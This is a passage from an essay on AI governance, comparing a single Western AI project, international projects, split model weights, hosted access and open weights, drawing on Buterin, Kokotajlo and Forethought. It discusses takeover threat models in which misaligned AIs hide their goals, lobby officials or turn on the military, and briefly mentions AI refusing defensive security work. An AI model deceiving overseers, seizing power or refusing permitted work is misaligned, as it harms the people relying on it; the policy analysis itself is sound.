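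Competition might even make AI safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Tom Davidson co-wrote, points out that companies have reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research so that they look more responsible than their rivals. They also have reason to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can probably tell whether a chatbot is rude, but they are much less likely to notice that an AI is hiding its goals, so competition for customers may do little about the problem that matters most here.

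Having several AI companies also helps only if a government uses them. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden suggested that the American government could buy military AI from more than one company, so that different units ran on different systems. Kokotajlo agreed that the country could build up its forces so that they would survive a betrayal by all of OpenBrain's AIs. He doesn't expect this to happen, because it would slow America down in the race with China, officials would already have decided that OpenBrain's AIs were aligned, and those AIs would be extremely good at lobbying.

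### One project against several

Anyone who wants to stop theft might go further and merge the leading companies into a single, heavily guarded national project, as the President does in the slowdown ending. The main objection to guarding weights closely is that the better a country protects its AI from spies, the more it may concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs the project. Forethought weighs the arguments for and against merging Western AI development in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power.

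A merger would remove the race between American companies, although teams inside the project could still compete. It would also pool the companies' chips, which might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by centralising its own AI development, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

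A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help with security, but it would also be a much more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. If a merger cut an attack's chance of success from 20% to 10%, but China then made two independent attempts instead of one, the chance of a theft would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%, almost the same as before. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China, which has the resources and the motive to try harder.

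Tight security may not require a merger, because the government could supply or demand strong protection for several companies. In the discussion of Forethought's note, a critic argued that each additional project adds people who could leak secrets or be spies. Another participant replied that a merged project might not have fewer people in total, and expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to SL4 and perhaps SL5, RAND's two highest security levels.

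The strongest argument against a merger is that it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and it wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with rivals. It would also be closely tied to the government. A few people could more easily use it to stage a coup, or secretly train its AIs to be loyal to them. Supporters of a merger can answer that laws could forbid the project from lobbying or investing in media companies, and could let many firms adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought thinks such rules would help but would be less reliable than competition, because a very powerful project could ignore them.

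It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power. It stresses how uncertain this is. It also says that its authors put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts that risk at 50% could accept all its arguments about power and still prefer a merger, if they thought a merger would make AI takeover much less likely.

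One critic compared each additional project to another draw from an urn containing both aligned and misaligned AIs. If every AI independently has a 30% chance of being aligned, five projects will probably include at least one aligned AI, but the chance that all five are aligned is only 0.2% (0.3⁵). Whether five projects are safer than one then depends on whether one good AI can protect people from four bad ones. Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about whether it can, and nobody can decide how many projects there should be without taking a view on that question. Another critic thought a merger's most important effect would be to slow progress a great deal, which people who want more time for safety work would see as an advantage.

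Davidson commented on Kokotajlo's post that, if Buterin is right about defence, people should be much happier with a world in which only one company solves alignment, and that this is a reason to oppose a single project. Kokotajlo shares the worry about relying on one dominant AI, but he wants governments to control AI development together instead of trusting competing companies to keep each other in check.

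### Sharing between states

Kokotajlo says such an arrangement would be "one hegemon" only in about the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He thinks it has a reasonable chance of working even if attack is generally easier than defence, which he believes is true of AI. He considers this an important advantage over Buterin's approach, which depends on defenders being able to withstand attacks.

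Noah Weinberger, a politics student who replied to him, thought the Security Council was a discouraging example, because the United States and China can each veto its proposals. He considered a treaty between the two countries possible in theory but expected agreements between middle powers, such as Canada and the European Union, to come sooner. Those agreements would be easier to reach, but they wouldn't restrain OpenBrain or DeepCent.

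States could also build AI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop advanced AI jointly, and what the best feasible version of such a project would look like. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. The author tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but expects many of the details to be wrong.

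A joint project would share safety knowledge better than the other routes, because researchers from all the member states could work on the same model and see the same test results. No member would have to trust a rival's word about what the AI could do. But the project would give several governments a say over one AI, and Buterin's defences need several AIs. If that AI were misaligned, its owners would have no comparable AI to use against it. Member states could instead pool their safety research and each train their own model. They would then have more than one chance of getting an aligned AI, but they would be racing each other again unless they agreed on limits.

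In late 2026, Buterin proposed a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). States could then share control of the model without trusting each other. In a simple version, three countries might each hold a third of the model's layers. The first country's computers would do the first part of every calculation and pass the result to the next country's. No country could run the model alone, and any of them could stop it by switching off its part.

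This would also protect the weights against theft. If a spy agency had a 20% chance of stealing each third, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 0.8% chance of stealing all three (0.2³). The model would run more slowly, because distant datacentres would have to exchange messages for every word it produced. And a country that could stop the model whenever it liked might use that power to blackmail the others.

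### Access without a copy

A developer that keeps its weights can still let other people use its model. It can check who they are, watch for misuse and cut them off, and it doesn't have to teach anyone how to run the safeguards. Such access, like Washington's offer of Elara-3 in the 2026 scenario, can give defenders a frontier model on the first day, whereas a thief needs months to build anything new.

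Access to a hosted model protects customers from criminals and hostile states, but not from the model itself. If Agent-5 is planning to attack people, a city gains no protection by using it to design air filters. Customers can reduce this problem by having one company's model check another's work, but that again requires several companies. Customers also depend on the owner's goodwill. A country that relied on an American model for its defence could lose access to it in a trade dispute.

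The owner's restrictions can also hinder defensive work. A commentary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026) called for looser cybersecurity restrictions on Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol. An AI that refuses to look for weaknesses in a hospital's software can't help the hospital fix them, even if it is right to refuse a stranger. A company could address this by giving wider access to organisations whose identity it has checked.

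Forethought suggests requiring some sharing so that no developer gains a decisive advantage. The leader would have to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It would also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute its best model used. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so a method that halves the chips needed for a training run counts as much as doubling the chips.

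If better algorithms and extra chips each double effective compute every eight months, a tenfold gap would put the buyers about 13 months behind the leader. If AI makes research on algorithms ten times faster, they would be about two and a half months behind, and if it makes it 25 times faster, about one month. The rule therefore keeps the gap in capability constant even when progress accelerates, while a thief's copy falls further behind every week. However, the buyers would inherit the leader's flaws, and each buyer would give spies another place to steal the weights from.

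Publishing the weights gives a model to far more people and cannot be undone. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. In cybersecurity, however, Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open model is six to seven months behind, about the lag that Kokotajlo considers too long. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open models as a possible safeguard against dependence on a few corporations, but notes that they also let criminals get help that a company could have refused. The Trump administration considered banning or limiting open weights in July 2026, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies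 responded by signing a letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

### What Buterin proposes now

Buterin has argued more insistently for spreading power since he replied to AI 2027. In his essay "Balance of power", he looked for ways to stop governments, corporations and uncontrolled crowds from becoming too strong. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes one answer, building products that work with a dominant company's system with or without the company's approval. U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* reports another, "mandatory diffusion", which would force closed systems to open up. In a May interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep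 people safe without taking away their freedom.

Buterin's most direct statement came on November 28 in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which attacks what Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Under it, the companies that take alignment seriously race as far ahead as they can, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin, who claims only medium confidence in his views, thinks this is in practice the same as the cruder argument that America must win because it is the good side.

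His objection is partly moral. He thinks people should use methods that would make the world better if everyone used them, and plan C isn't one of them. If several companies followed it, each might treat the others' progress as a threat, and the plan would become another arms race, according to EconoTimes. He also doubts that the leader would necessarily manage to align its AI, or keep control of it under so much pressure.

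Alexander replied that a pause agreed by everyone is his first choice as well. He and Buterin seem to disagree mainly about what to do if that fails. Alexander would rather have the most careful companies in the lead. Buterin would give defensive tools to as many people as possible, and he has some sympathy for open-weights developers in China and elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists the parts of Buterin's alternative as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

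His opponents can cite recent events. In early December, American security agencies and companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption after advances in breaking codes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, takes this as a sign that AI will acquire abilities nobody planned for, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before criminals have the same tools, but it helps the rest of the world only if the companies share their warnings and repairs, as they did in this case.

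### Locked weights and shared defences

Much of what Buterin wants can be shared while the weights stay secure. People can use an air filter or corrected software without having the AI that designed it. A company could let a power utility's engineers use its best model under supervision to look for flaws in their software, and a second company's model could check the repairs. Everyone could then install the corrected software without either company handing over its weights.

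Secure hardware could also serve both purposes. In his reply to AI 2027, Buterin mentions IRIS, a project to make chips easier to inspect, and calls for factories that build critical parts in ways outsiders can verify. Such chips would make datacentres harder to break into and help inspectors check compliance with a treaty on advanced hardware. He insists that the treaty must cover military projects, because he regards them as the main source of danger.

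Buterin's personal analyser is harder to reconcile with tight security, because its weights must be on its owner's device. A small or older open model might be good enough against ordinary fraud. Against a superintelligent persuader, he wants an analyser only slightly weaker than the persuader, and no careful developer would put such a model on millions of phones. A parliament could perhaps run a licensed copy in its own guarded datacentre, provided it came from a different developer than the AI trying to persuade its members. That would protect the officials Buterin cares about most, but the datacentre would be one more site to defend.

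His political aims are even harder to satisfy. If a few companies hold all the best weights, other countries can use their AI only as long as the companies and their governments allow it. Compulsory access, split weights or several independent suppliers would reduce this dependence but not remove it. Defensive tools might not be enough on their own. Kokotajlo points out that even if superintelligent hackers couldn't break into France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

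Tight security supports the route that Kokotajlo finds most hopeful. A careful company with a three-month lead has little reason to slow down for alignment work if it expects a rival to erase that lead by stealing its weights. If its weights were well guarded, it could spend some of those months on safety and still be close enough to the frontier to help others defend themselves.
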